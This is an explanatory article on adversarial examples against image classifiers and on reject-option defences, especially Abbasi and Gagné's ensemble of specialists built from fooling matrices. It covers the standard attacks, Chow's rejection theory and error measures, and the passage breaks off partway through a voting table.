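# Rejecting suspicious inputs: detecting adversarial examples by the few classes they are mistaken for

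## Adversarial examples and the option to refuse an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The input is usually a photograph. For example, a neural network that correctly labels a picture of an aeroplane may label it a bird after someone adds a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and researchers have looked for defences ever since. Most try to build a robust classifier, which gives the right class even for an altered input, while others let the classifier decline to label an input.

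In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) found that when they altered images from one class, the network mostly mistook them for members of a few other classes. They trained several networks on subsets of the classes that followed this pattern, and proposed refusing inputs on which the networks disagreed. The usual alternative is adversarial training, in which a developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. They argued that this protects a network against the types of attack in the training data but not necessarily against others, and that it can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. They preferred to treat an adversarial example as something unknown that the system should reject.

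### From scores to confidences

A classifier assigns each input to one of K classes. A network receives an image as a list of numbers, which experimenters usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. MNIST, a standard test set, contains greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Each has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

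From this list the network computes one score per class, and a function named softmax turns the scores z₁ to z_K into shares that add up to 1:

confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Scores of 5, 2 and 1 for three classes become confidences of about 94%, 5% and 2%. The network's answer is the class with the highest confidence. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. In this example, the loss is about 0.07 if the first class is correct and about 3 if the second is correct.

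A confidence of 94% is often not the chance that the answer is right, because softmax compares the classes only with each other. Adding 10 to every score leaves the confidences unchanged. Even a picture of static gets confidences that add up to 1, and one of them may be large. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* that such networks are badly calibrated and mislabel adversarial examples with high confidence.

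### How large a change, and how attackers find it

The source class is the true class of the altered input. The target class is the wrong class that the classifier gives it, whether or not the attacker chose that class. The change needs a numerical limit, because a large enough change really does turn a picture of an aeroplane into a picture of a bird. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance.

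Two distances recur in measuring how much an attack changes an input. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker shifts every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 255, the L∞ distance is 0.031 and the L2 distance is about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives nearly the same L2 distance, 1.73, but an L∞ distance of 1. An attack budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance it refers to. Abbasi and Gagné reported a third measure, the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values in the image, which makes images of different sizes comparable.

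The simplest of the attacks that matter here is the fast gradient sign, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h(x), y))

Here x is the original input, y its source class, h the network and L the loss. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL at each number in the input shows whether raising that number would raise the loss. The attack uses only these signs, moving every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It takes one gradient computation and uses the whole L∞ budget. To target a particular wrong class, the attacker replaces y with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

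Projected gradient descent repeats the idea in many small steps, often starting from a random point within the budget. If a step takes the input outside the budget, the attack moves it back inside. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at each step, it finds mistakes that a single large step misses.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for a small change instead of making one of a fixed size. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the input, moves the input across the closest one, and repeats until the label changes. Carlini-Wagner minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive until the score of the target class exceeds all the others by a margin κ. Because this is slow, Abbasi and colleagues made only 200 Carlini-Wagner examples for a test in 2020, compared with 2,000 fast gradient sign examples. Szegedy and colleagues' original method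 of 2013 also searched for the smallest sufficient change and also required a lot of computation.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a class the attacker chose beforehand, which is usually harder to achieve. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can use either kind, but one who wants the car to read the sign as a speed limit of 100 needs a targeted attack.

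Attackers often do not need access to the network they want to fool, because an adversarial example made on one network frequently fools another trained separately for the same task. This effect is called transfer. Some attacks produce examples that transfer better than others. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, a larger margin κ produces examples that the first network mislabels more confidently and that transfer better.

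Abbasi and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access. In their black-box setting, the attacker does not know about the defence, makes adversarial examples on an ordinary network and relies on them transferring to the defended system. (Other writers use "black-box" for an attacker who can send inputs to the real system and see its answers, which is much more access.) A grey-box attacker knows how the defence works but not its parameters, and may build a copy to practise on. A white-box attacker has access to everything, including the parameters.

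An attacker may not make good use of the access they have. A static attacker ignores the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. For example, someone with white-box access to both a classifier and a separate alarm is still static if they run a standard attack on the classifier and ignore the alarm. Many defences have looked strong only against static attackers, so the success rates below are hard to interpret without knowing which kind the experimenters played.

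### The reject option

A reject option is an extra output that lets a model decline to classify an input. It is much older than adversarial examples. C. K. Chow worked out its theory in a 1957 paper on reading machines (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). One application was reading numerals printed in magnetic ink. The machine had to identify each numeral from the electrical signal it produced in a read head. Worn print and electronic noise made some signals ambiguous between two numerals.

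Chow weighted every outcome by the loss it causes, with correct readings weighted least, rejections more, and misreadings most. Misreadings could have different weights, and he remarked that mistaking a four for an asterisk may be less serious than mistaking it for a nine. The best machine calculates the expected loss of each possible decision, including rejection, and chooses the one with the lowest.

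With simple losses, this becomes a threshold. Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer 1 and a rejection c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an average loss of 1 − p, so the machine should answer when p is above 1 − c and reject when it is below. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and c = 0.2. The decision depends only on whether one of the classes has a probability above 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

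Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) and showed that one can calculate the best machine's error rate from its reject rates. The two are linked because the threshold determines how many further rejections it takes to avoid one error. When the likeliest class has a probability of exactly 0.8, the machine is wrong one time in five. If the threshold rises just past 0.8, every five further rejections therefore avoid one error and lose four correct answers. Around 0.9, it takes ten further rejections to avoid one error. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most later work on rejection to these two papers.

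For a neural network, the usual rule uses the network's confidence in place of the true probability. The network answers with the class of highest confidence if that confidence exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise rejects the input. Abbasi and colleagues write a rejection as an extra class, K + 1. A classifier with a reject option meant to catch adversarial examples is a detector, and this rule gives about the simplest detector possible.

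Substituting a network's confidence for the true probabilities weakens Chow's rule more than it seems to. Chow assumed that the machine knows the true probabilities and that the noise doesn't depend on what the machine does. A network's confidence is only an estimate, and an attacker searches for inputs where that estimate is badly wrong. Worn print distorts signals at random, while an attacker can try allowed changes until one raises the confidence in a wrong class above τ.

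The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of rejection. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs in regions where the classes overlap or the model fits badly. Novelty rejection is for inputs unlike the training data, among which the survey lists adversarial examples. An ordinary classifying network learns where the boundaries between classes run, which supports ambiguity rejection, but it learns little about how common a given input is, which novelty rejection requires. A threshold on one network's confidence therefore catches inputs classified with low confidence but can miss a well-made adversarial example, which the network may classify with high confidence. Detectors need another signal, such as disagreement among the networks in the specialists ensemble.

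### Counting the errors

A model with a reject option can fail in more ways than one without. Abbasi and colleagues use two rates. E_A is the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies and does not reject:

E_A = (adversarial examples misclassified and accepted) / (all adversarial examples tested)

E_D covers clean inputs, the unaltered ones, and adds two kinds of failure:

E_D = (clean inputs misclassified and accepted + clean inputs classified correctly but rejected) / (all clean inputs tested)

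Raising the threshold τ lowers E_A, because the model rejects more adversarial examples, but eventually raises E_D. These formulas are from 2020. The 2017 formula for E_D, as printed, counts a rejected input twice if the network classified it correctly, so it overstates the error.

E_A is an average over a particular batch of adversarial examples made beforehand, a weakness that no change of formula can fix. Examples that failed to transfer, which the model classifies correctly, lower E_A just as detected ones do. A low E_A also does not show how the model handles examples outside the batch.

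Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a stricter standard, stated here as robust accuracy with rejection. It is the share of inputs x, with true class y, that meet both of these conditions:

- the model classifies the clean input x as y;
- for every altered input within distance ε of x, the model either answers y or rejects.

An input counts as an error if even one point within the budget is bad. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything, which would otherwise score perfectly. It also counts every rejected clean input as an error, even if the network would have mislabelled it. E_D is milder because it does not count a rejection as an error when the network would have mislabelled the input. A hypothetical batch of 1,000 clean images shows how much the two counts can differ.

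| Network's label, and what the model did | Images | Errors, E_D of 2020 | Errors, E_D of 2017 as printed | Errors, robust accuracy with rejection (clean condition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, rejected | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong, accepted | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong, rejected | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 (7%) | 150 (15%) | 100 (10%) |

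Experimenters cannot try every altered input within the budget, so they run the strongest attack they have. The accuracy they measure is an upper limit on robust accuracy with rejection, because a better attack can only lower it. For some models, a proof also gives a lower limit. Tramèr's main theorem uses this definition of robust accuracy with rejection. It states that if a detector is good by this standard, then there is an equally good, though very slow, classifier at half the budget.

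The standard is lenient in that it does not penalize a model for rejecting an altered input, even when no attacker altered it. A little sensor noise in a camera also moves an image a short distance, and a model could reject all such images without penalty as long as it answered on the clean test set.

### What a refusal costs

The share of rejected inputs that are attacks also depends on how often attacks happen, which none of these rates measures. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector rejects 90% of attacks and 1% of clean inputs. Out of a million inputs, it rejects 90 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so about 0.9% of its rejections are attacks.

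Even if a detector caught every attack, attacks would still make up just under 1% of its rejections, because false alarms would far outnumber them. For half of all rejections to be attacks, the detector could reject only about 9 clean inputs in 100,000. The original detector would be more useful where attacks are more common. If one input in 100 were an attack, attacks would make up 48% of its rejections.

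Whether 10,089 rejections per million is a lot depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. If a person can review them at 30 seconds each, the work takes about 84 hours, and the reviewer sees an attack roughly once an hour. The reviewer can also classify the adversarial examples correctly, since the changes in them are too small to mislead a human eye. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where the classifier handles the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to a human. In Chow's terms, c is small, so a cautious threshold is worthwhile. This assumes that the reviewer stays attentive through more than a hundred false alarms an hour.

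When nobody can review a rejected input, the system still has to act. A car that can't classify a road sign has to brake or drive on. An upload filter that leaves a picture unclassified has to block it or let it through, and blocking harms the 9,999 people who did nothing wrong. As c, the penalty for rejecting an input, rises towards 1, the penalty for a wrong answer, Chow's rule rejects fewer inputs. With ten classes, it stops rejecting altogether once c reaches 0.9, because the most likely class always has a probability of at least 0.1.

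An attacker may also want the system to refuse an input. Someone who only needs to stop the car from reading the sign succeeds when the detector rejects the image, although robust accuracy with rejection counts this as a success for the defence. An attacker who can try again also benefits if the system keeps no record of rejected inputs. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting past the detector, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. A person reviewing rejections might notice repeated failures from the same sender, but an automatic system would have to be built to track them.

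## Which wrong classes adversarial examples are given

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2022) used projected gradient descent to attack an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The network labelled almost half of the altered dogs as cats and more than 40% of the altered cats as dogs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if the nine wrong labels were equally likely, each would go to about 11% of the altered dogs. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong label would have counted as a success.

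Adversarial examples tend to end up in a few target classes, a tendency called concentration. Often the likely target classes depend on the source class, as they do for cats and dogs. With some attacks, though, images of nearly every class end up with the same few labels.

### Fooling matrices

A fooling matrix has a row for each source class and a column for each target class. Each cell holds the share of that row's adversarial examples that the network puts in that column's class. Abbasi and Gagné made one matrix for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, each from 5,000 fast gradient sign examples, 500 per source class. In both, the examples from each source class were concentrated in a few target classes. Abbasi and colleagues made another CIFAR-10 matrix of the same size in 2020 and reported the same pattern. Chance can't explain this concentration, because if all nine wrong classes were equally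 likely, a cell would typically differ from 11% by only about 1.4 percentage points with 500 examples.

*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) reports how a network classified 1,135 MNIST images of the digit 1 after they were altered by the fast gradient sign method with a step of 0.2. The network classified 52.4% of them as an 8, 12.3% as a 2 and 9.2% as a 3. The remaining 26% includes the other six wrong digits and any images still classified correctly.

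A handwritten 1 doesn't look much like an 8, and one might have expected more 7s. A single row can't show whether 8 is a common mistake for 1s in particular or for every digit. For each source class, Abbasi and Gagné listed the most common target classes until the list covered at least 80% of the mistakes. If the mistakes were spread evenly, each list would need eight of the nine wrong classes. No two source classes had the same list on either dataset, whereas most of the lists would have been identical if the same two or three labels had dominated every row. This is only weak evidence that the source class mattered, because a single different class is enough to make two lists differ.

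Adversarially trained models also mistake each class mostly for a few others. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined 17 of the most robust CIFAR-10 models under an automatic version of projected gradient descent. In their average confusion matrix, only a few cells had large values, and most of the confusion was within pairs of classes. Some of these pairs look alike, such as cat and dog or car and truck, while others mainly share a background, such as plane and ship or deer and frog.

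*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found similar results for robust models on six datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the models often confused 6 and 8. On CIFAR-10, few mistakes were between animals and vehicles. Hou and colleagues tried to reduce the confusion by giving similar classes more weight during adversarial training. The share of altered dog images that the network took for cats fell to 30.6%, which is still almost three times what an equal split among the wrong classes would give.

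### A thousand classes

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, such as breeds of dog. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started with 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly. Five of the networks were convolutional, the standard design for images at the time, and two were vision transformers, a newer design. The researchers made adversarial examples on one network and recorded how the others labelled them. They collected 289,244 that transferred, 173,549 made with projected gradient descent and 115,695 with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

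Both attacks targeted a selected class on the first network, but targeted attacks on ImageNet rarely make a second network predict the target class. Most of the labels are therefore mistakes the second network made on images pushed towards some other class.

Ozbulak and colleagues compared each label with the five classes that the second network had ranked highest for the unaltered image. The top class was the correct one, which leaves four wrong classes out of 999. If every wrong class were equally likely, those four would account for 0.4% of the adversarial examples. They accounted for 71.1%, and the two highest-ranked wrong classes alone for 59.6%. (The paper's text also gives a count of 215,717, which would be 75%, but the table's separate rows average to about 71%.)

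The classes also belong to larger groups from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The table below shows how often the wrong label came from the same group as the right one, and how often it would if all wrong classes were equally likely.

| Group of the source image | Classes in the group | Wrong label from the same group | If all wrong classes were equally likely | Wrong label from the top five |
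|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 68.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Group size doesn't explain why canines and devices differ in how often they are mistaken for another class in their group, although such mistakes are more likely in larger groups. Dog breeds look alike, while devices have little in common except that people use them. Adversarial images of mechanisms were classified as other mechanisms hardly more often than chance, yet 63.8% of them were given one of the network's top five classes for the clean image. The network's ranking of classes for the clean image predicted the wrong class better than the meaning of the class names did.

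Ozbulak and colleagues gave projected gradient descent a large budget of 38/255 to get many examples that transfer. This is nearly five times the 8/255 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and gave almost the same top-five share, 70.5% against 71.5% for projected gradient descent. However, the researchers ran it with a margin κ of 20, which also makes the changes larger than needed to fool the first network. Neither figure therefore covers the smallest changes that work.

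Ozbulak and colleagues also ask whether all of these mistakes should count as successful attacks. Mistaking one brown dog breed for another is a plausible error and does much less harm than misreading a road sign, but an untargeted success rate on ImageNet counts both kinds of error equally.

### The nearest boundary

A linear classifier shows why an attack would favour some classes. It computes the score of class j as zⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ, where x is the input, wⱼ is a list of weights and bⱼ is a constant. Suppose that the source class s has the highest score. If the attacker adds a change r to the input, the gap between s and j changes by (wₛ − wⱼ) · r. The gap closes fastest when r points in the direction wⱼ − wₛ, and then each unit of length closes it by the length of wₛ − wⱼ. The L2 distance to the boundary with class j is therefore

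dⱼ = (zₛ − zⱼ) / ‖wₛ − wⱼ‖₂

The smallest successful untargeted change crosses the boundary with the smallest dⱼ. Hou and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner for the same idea, that an untargeted attack is an efficient way to attack every target class and keep the closest result.

The nearest class is often, but not always, the runner-up, which is the wrong class with the highest score. Here is an example with four classes and an input of two numbers, both equal to 1.

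| Class | Weights | Constant | Score | Confidence | Gap to aeroplane | Length of weight difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | (1, 1) | 4 | 6 | 66% | | | |
| Ship | (1, 2) | 2 | 5 | 24% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bird | (5, 1) | −2 | 4 | 9% | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Truck | (4, 5) | −7 | 2 | 1% | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

Ship has the second-highest score, but its boundary is the farthest away because its weights are so close to the aeroplane's that most changes to the input raise or lower both scores together. Bird's score is further behind, but the attacker only has to raise the input's first number from 1 to just over 1.5 to close the gap. Similarity between two classes therefore tends to make the gap between their scores smaller, which brings the boundary closer, but it also makes their weights more alike, which moves the boundary away.

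The fast gradient sign doesn't look for the nearest boundary. It follows the gradient of the loss, which for a linear classifier is

∇L = Σ pⱼ (wⱼ − wₛ), summed over all wrong classes j

where pⱼ is the confidence in class j. Every wrong class pulls the input towards itself in proportion to its confidence. Hou and colleagues derive a version of this formula for the last layer of a network. They leave out wₛ, on the assumption that the network classifies clean images perfectly, and conclude that untargeted attacks are really aimed at similar classes. Repeated steps strengthen the effect, because a wrong class that gains confidence in one step has more weight in the next.

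In the four-class example, both numbers in the gradient are positive, so the fast gradient sign method raises both inputs by ε. With a step of 0.6, bird has the highest score, 7.6 against 7.4 for truck. With a step of 1, truck has the highest score, 11 against 10 for bird, because the larger step moves the input past the bird region and into the truck region. A fooling matrix therefore depends on the attack and its budget as well as on the network. This matters for the matrices of Abbasi and Gagné, who used a one-step attack. For their test images, they chose a step large enough to fool the attacked network on every image it had classified correctly, so the step must have been larger than many of those images needed.

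The boundaries of a deep network are curved, so the distance formula is only approximate. DeepFool applies the formula at each step, using the gradient of each score in place of the weights.

### Dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that would fool a network on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. When the current pattern fails to fool the network on an image, it finds the smallest further change that does, adds it to the pattern and brings the result back within a size limit. They used 10,000 ImageNet images and an L∞ limit of 10 on the 255-point pixel scale. On 50,000 other images, the patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on which of six networks was tested.

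For one of these networks, GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its altered images received. The drawing split into separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows pointed to one label. The algorithm had not aimed at these dominant labels. They suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images and are therefore easy to reach from many points in it.

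The linear classifier also makes this result less surprising. Adding a fixed pattern v raises the score of class j by wⱼ · v, whatever the image. In the four-class example, raising the first number by 1 adds 5 to the score for bird, 4 to truck, and 1 each to aeroplane and ship. Bird gains the most on every image, so a large enough increase makes it the highest-scoring class on all of them. An attacker who changes each image separately can move it towards its nearest boundary, but a universal pattern moves every image in the same direction.

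For this to work on a deep network, the boundaries near different images must face in similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this on the network CaffeNet by computing the smallest change that fooled it on each of many images. These changes had much more in common than random directions do. A random combination of their 100 main directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with only 10% for a random pattern of the same length in any direction.

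Later attacks made one label dominate even more. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, made patterns that move an image's features, the values in the network's last layer before the scores, away from their original direction. Although the method doesn't target any particular label, about 93% of altered ImageNet images received the same label on VGG-16 and VGG-19, as did between 64% and 79% on three vision transformers. Each label accounts for 0.1% of clean images. The effect was weaker on AlexNet, where the top label accounted for 35% of altered images, and on ResNet-50, where it accounted for 51% and the top three for 83%. On every network, the most common label was also the one the network gave to the pattern by itself.

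*Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method, which looks for a pattern that makes the network's output the same with an image as without one. Four networks each gave a single label to between 78% and 93% of the altered images, but this partly measures how well the method achieved its aim. The dominant label was "common iguana" for VGG-19 and "theater curtain" for ResNet-152. For VGG-16 it was "sock" when the researchers computed the pattern from ImageNet photographs and "church" when they used photographs from another collection, COCO. In *FG-UAP* the dominant label for VGG-16 was "brain coral". One network can therefore have several dominant labels, so a defender can't list them all from one attack.

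The patterns seem to work by adding features of the target class. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, made universal patterns aimed at each of ten broad ImageNet classes. When they increased the contrast, they could see dog heads, birds and the outlines of cars, and the most recognisable parts of a pattern were also the most effective. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found that targeted universal patterns raise a network's confidence in a class early in the computation. It attributes this to the pattern's features overriding those in the original image, which would also explain why the source class has so little influence on the label.

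### Whether different networks make the same mistake

Abbasi and colleagues said they built their matrix from fast gradient sign examples because these take little computation to make and because different classifiers tend to mistake them for the same classes. The second reason is important because the attacker may use a different network from the one used to build the matrix.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that when two ImageNet networks both mislabelled an altered image, they tended to give it the same wrong label, even though there were 1,000 classes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues offer a possible reason in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They measured the decision boundaries of different models and found them close together in every kind of direction they tried, including directions unrelated to an attack.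 If two networks have nearly the same boundaries around an image, the nearest wrong class will usually be the same for both.

However, networks fooled by the same adversarial example do not always choose the same wrong class. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) found that a second network made the same mistake as the first more often than a different one, but that different mistakes occurred even between similar models and at every size of change. They attribute the different mistakes to non-robust features, patterns that help to predict a class but mean nothing to a person. Two networks can use the same pattern differently, so a change to it may push them towards different classes.

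Universal patterns depend even more on the network. Ye, Cheng and Huang's pattern for VGG-16 fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 93% of images, but it fooled DeiT-B, the largest transformer they tested, on only 14%. Park and colleagues found that targeted universal patterns made a second network choose the target class much less often than changes made for a single image did.

When networks share mistakes, a matrix from one network can predict the target classes on another, so the defender doesn't need to know which network the attacker used. But a second network trained in the same way will often give the same wrong label, so the defender can't count on disagreement between ordinary networks to reveal the attack.

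### How much a label gives away

A targeted attacker can avoid the common target classes if a defence checks for them. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) measured a targeted attack's success rate and the average change it made to the input for each pair of source and target classes. Some pairs were harder than others, so an attacker who avoids the easy ones can succeed less often or have to change the input more.

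Universal patterns were moderately less successful when aimed at a label other than the one an untargeted pattern favoured. Ye, Cheng and Huang aimed patterns at ten arbitrary classes on VGG-16, with the same budget as before, and between 73% and 84% of the altered images received the chosen label. When they aimed at brain coral, which their untargeted pattern had already favoured, the share was 94%, or 10 to 21 percentage points higher.

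Mistakes on clean images also cluster in a few classes. Abbasi and Gagné took the idea of grouping classes by confusion from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who had used ordinary training images. When a network mistakes a dog for a cat, the image may have been altered, or it may just show a fluffy dog in poor light. A fooling matrix made only from adversarial examples can't distinguish these cases, because it shows which classes adversarial examples are mistaken for but not how often clean images are mistaken for the same classes.

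Most images that get a common target label are labelled correctly. Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, with equal numbers from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and one image in 100 is an attack. It then receives 100 altered dogs, about 50 of which the network labels "cat", and 9,900 unaltered cats. Abbasi and Gagné's network classified 8,152 of 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and at that rate it would label about 8,000 of the unaltered cats "cat". Altered dogs would make up well under 1% of the images with that label, so rejecting every "cat" would be useless.

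A dominant label is easier to notice across many images. If a classifier suddenly labels most of a day's photographs as brain coral, something is wrong. But an attacker who alters only one image doesn't produce this sign, and one who alters many can use several patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got five quite different patterns for GoogLeNet just by shuffling the images their algorithm used.

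A defender needs more than an image's label to judge whether that image, on its own, is adversarial. Abbasi and Gagné hoped to get the extra evidence from disagreement among their networks.

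## The 2017 ensemble of specialists

Abbasi and Gagné's defence uses 21 networks for a task with ten classes. The fooling matrix determines which classes each network learns. Each network votes for a class, and the system gives a confident answer only if some class gets the vote of every network trained on it.

### Treating an attack as an unknown input

Adversarial training can leave a network vulnerable to attacks it wasn't trained on. Andras Rozsa and colleagues tried to reduce this weakness in 2016 by altering each training image with several algorithms, but Abbasi and Gagné argued that an attacker could still find others.

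They turned instead to open-set recognition, which deals with inputs unlike anything in the training data. Abbasi's doctoral thesis, *Toward Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2020), illustrates the danger with a machine that reads the digits on cheques. The machine assigns a digit to any picture, often with high confidence, so someone could use pictures without digits to make an illegitimate transfer look normal.

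In 2016 Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult added a layer to a network to detect pictures from unfamiliar classes, as well as synthetic pictures that a network labels confidently but that mean nothing to a person. They reported that it missed adversarial examples whose source and target classes are close together. Abbasi and Gagné's defence aims to catch these examples, which they say include those made by fast gradient sign and DeepFool.

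The comparison with unknown classes is imperfect, because an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, and a person could easily label it. It is unknown only in that the training data contain nothing quite like it. Rejecting it therefore gives up a possible correct answer, whereas a picture of something outside the ten classes has no correct answer among them.

Abbasi and Gagné's poster for the paper includes an example from Goodfellow and colleagues in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels a slightly altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Any confidence threshold high enough to reject the altered photograph would also reject the original. Abbasi and Gagné wanted a system whose confidence would fall on altered images and stay high on clean ones, and they expected an ensemble of sufficiently different networks to behave this way.

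### Dividing up the classes

For each class, the common target classes that together account for at least 80% of the mistakes form one subset, and all the other classes form a complementary subset. A class can't be mistaken for itself, so it always falls into its own complementary subset.

In the CIFAR-10 matrix, 43.4% of the altered cats became frogs, 20.9% deer, 12.6% birds and 7.4% trucks. The first three cover only 76.9%, so the list also needs trucks, which bring it to 84.3%. Applying the rule to every row gives these subsets:

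| Row | Most common target classes | Share of mistakes covered | Complementary subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | bird, truck, frog, ship, deer | 92.6% | aeroplane, car, cat, dog, horse |
| Car | truck, ship, frog | 81.7% | aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, horse |
| Bird | frog, deer, cat, truck | 88.7% | aeroplane, car, bird, dog, horse, ship |
| Cat | frog, deer, bird, truck | 84.3% | aeroplane, car, cat, dog, horse, ship |
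| Deer | frog, bird, horse | 81.9% | aeroplane, car, cat, deer, dog, ship, truck |
| Dog | frog, bird, deer, cat | 84.7% | aeroplane, car, dog, horse, ship, truck |
| Frog | deer, bird, cat | 86.1% | aeroplane, car, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck |
| Horse | frog, deer, bird | 86.0% | aeroplane, car, cat, dog, horse, ship, truck |
| Ship | truck, bird, frog, aeroplane | 83.4% | car, cat, deer, dog, horse, ship |
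| Truck | frog, car, deer, bird | 86.7% | aeroplane, cat, dog, horse, ship, truck |

(The paper gives 500 examples per class for this matrix, but the percentages are all multiples of 0.02, which fits 5,000 per class better.)

Abbasi and Gagné train one specialist on each subset, using only the training images from its classes. For example, the specialist for the car row's list is trained on 15,000 images to tell trucks, ships and frogs apart. On MNIST, one specialist learns only the digits 5 and 8, because they already account for 81.8% of the mistakes on altered 3s. Abbasi and Gagné also add a generalist, a network trained on all the classes. With K classes, the full ensemble, which they call "specialists+1", has 2K specialists and one generalist, or 21 networks when K is 10.

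Exactly K + 1 members cover each class, meaning that their training data include it. Each row splits the K classes into two subsets, so a class belongs to one subset per row, or K in total, and the generalist covers it too. For example, ten specialists and the generalist cover frog, which is on the lists of all nine other classes and in one complementary subset. The same number cover dog, which is on no list and in all ten complementary subsets.

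The count would be lower if two rows produced the same subset, because Abbasi and Gagné would then drop the duplicate. They found no duplicates on either dataset, but many of the lists are nearly the same. Frog, deer and bird appear together on five of the ten lists, and the horse, cat and truck lists differ by only a class or two. The specialists trained on these lists are therefore probably more alike than the absence of duplicates suggests.

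The ensemble also takes more computation than a single network. Eleven of its 21 networks train on each image, so one pass through the training data takes about 11 times as much work. Classifying an image requires running all 21.

### Counting the votes

Abbasi and Gagné combined the networks by having all of them vote, because they didn't know which ones covered the input's true class. They couldn't rely on the generalist to choose the relevant specialists, since adversarial examples usually fool it.

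A member votes for the class in which it has the highest confidence. A specialist can vote only for classes in its subset, and Abbasi and colleagues specify in the 2020 version that its confidence in every other class is zero. The system then combines the members' confidences as follows:

- If all K + 1 members that cover a class vote for it, the system averages the confidences of those members and ignores the rest.
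- If no class gets all K + 1 of its possible votes, the system averages the confidences of all 2K + 1 members.

The system takes the highest average as its confidence and rejects the image if that confidence is below the threshold τ. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that at most one class can win unanimously. A unanimous win requires the generalist's vote, and the generalist votes for only one class.

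For the classes cat and dog, the CIFAR-10 subsets divide the 21 members into four groups. The table shows how the groups might vote on a clean image of a cat and on one that an attacker has altered so that another network classifies it as a dog.

| Classes that the member covers | Members | Vote on the clean cat | Possible vote on the altered cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 8 | cat | dog |
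| Cat only | 3 | cat | cat |
| Dog only | 3 | anything in the subset | horse |
| Neither | 7 | anything in the subset | frog, deer or bird |

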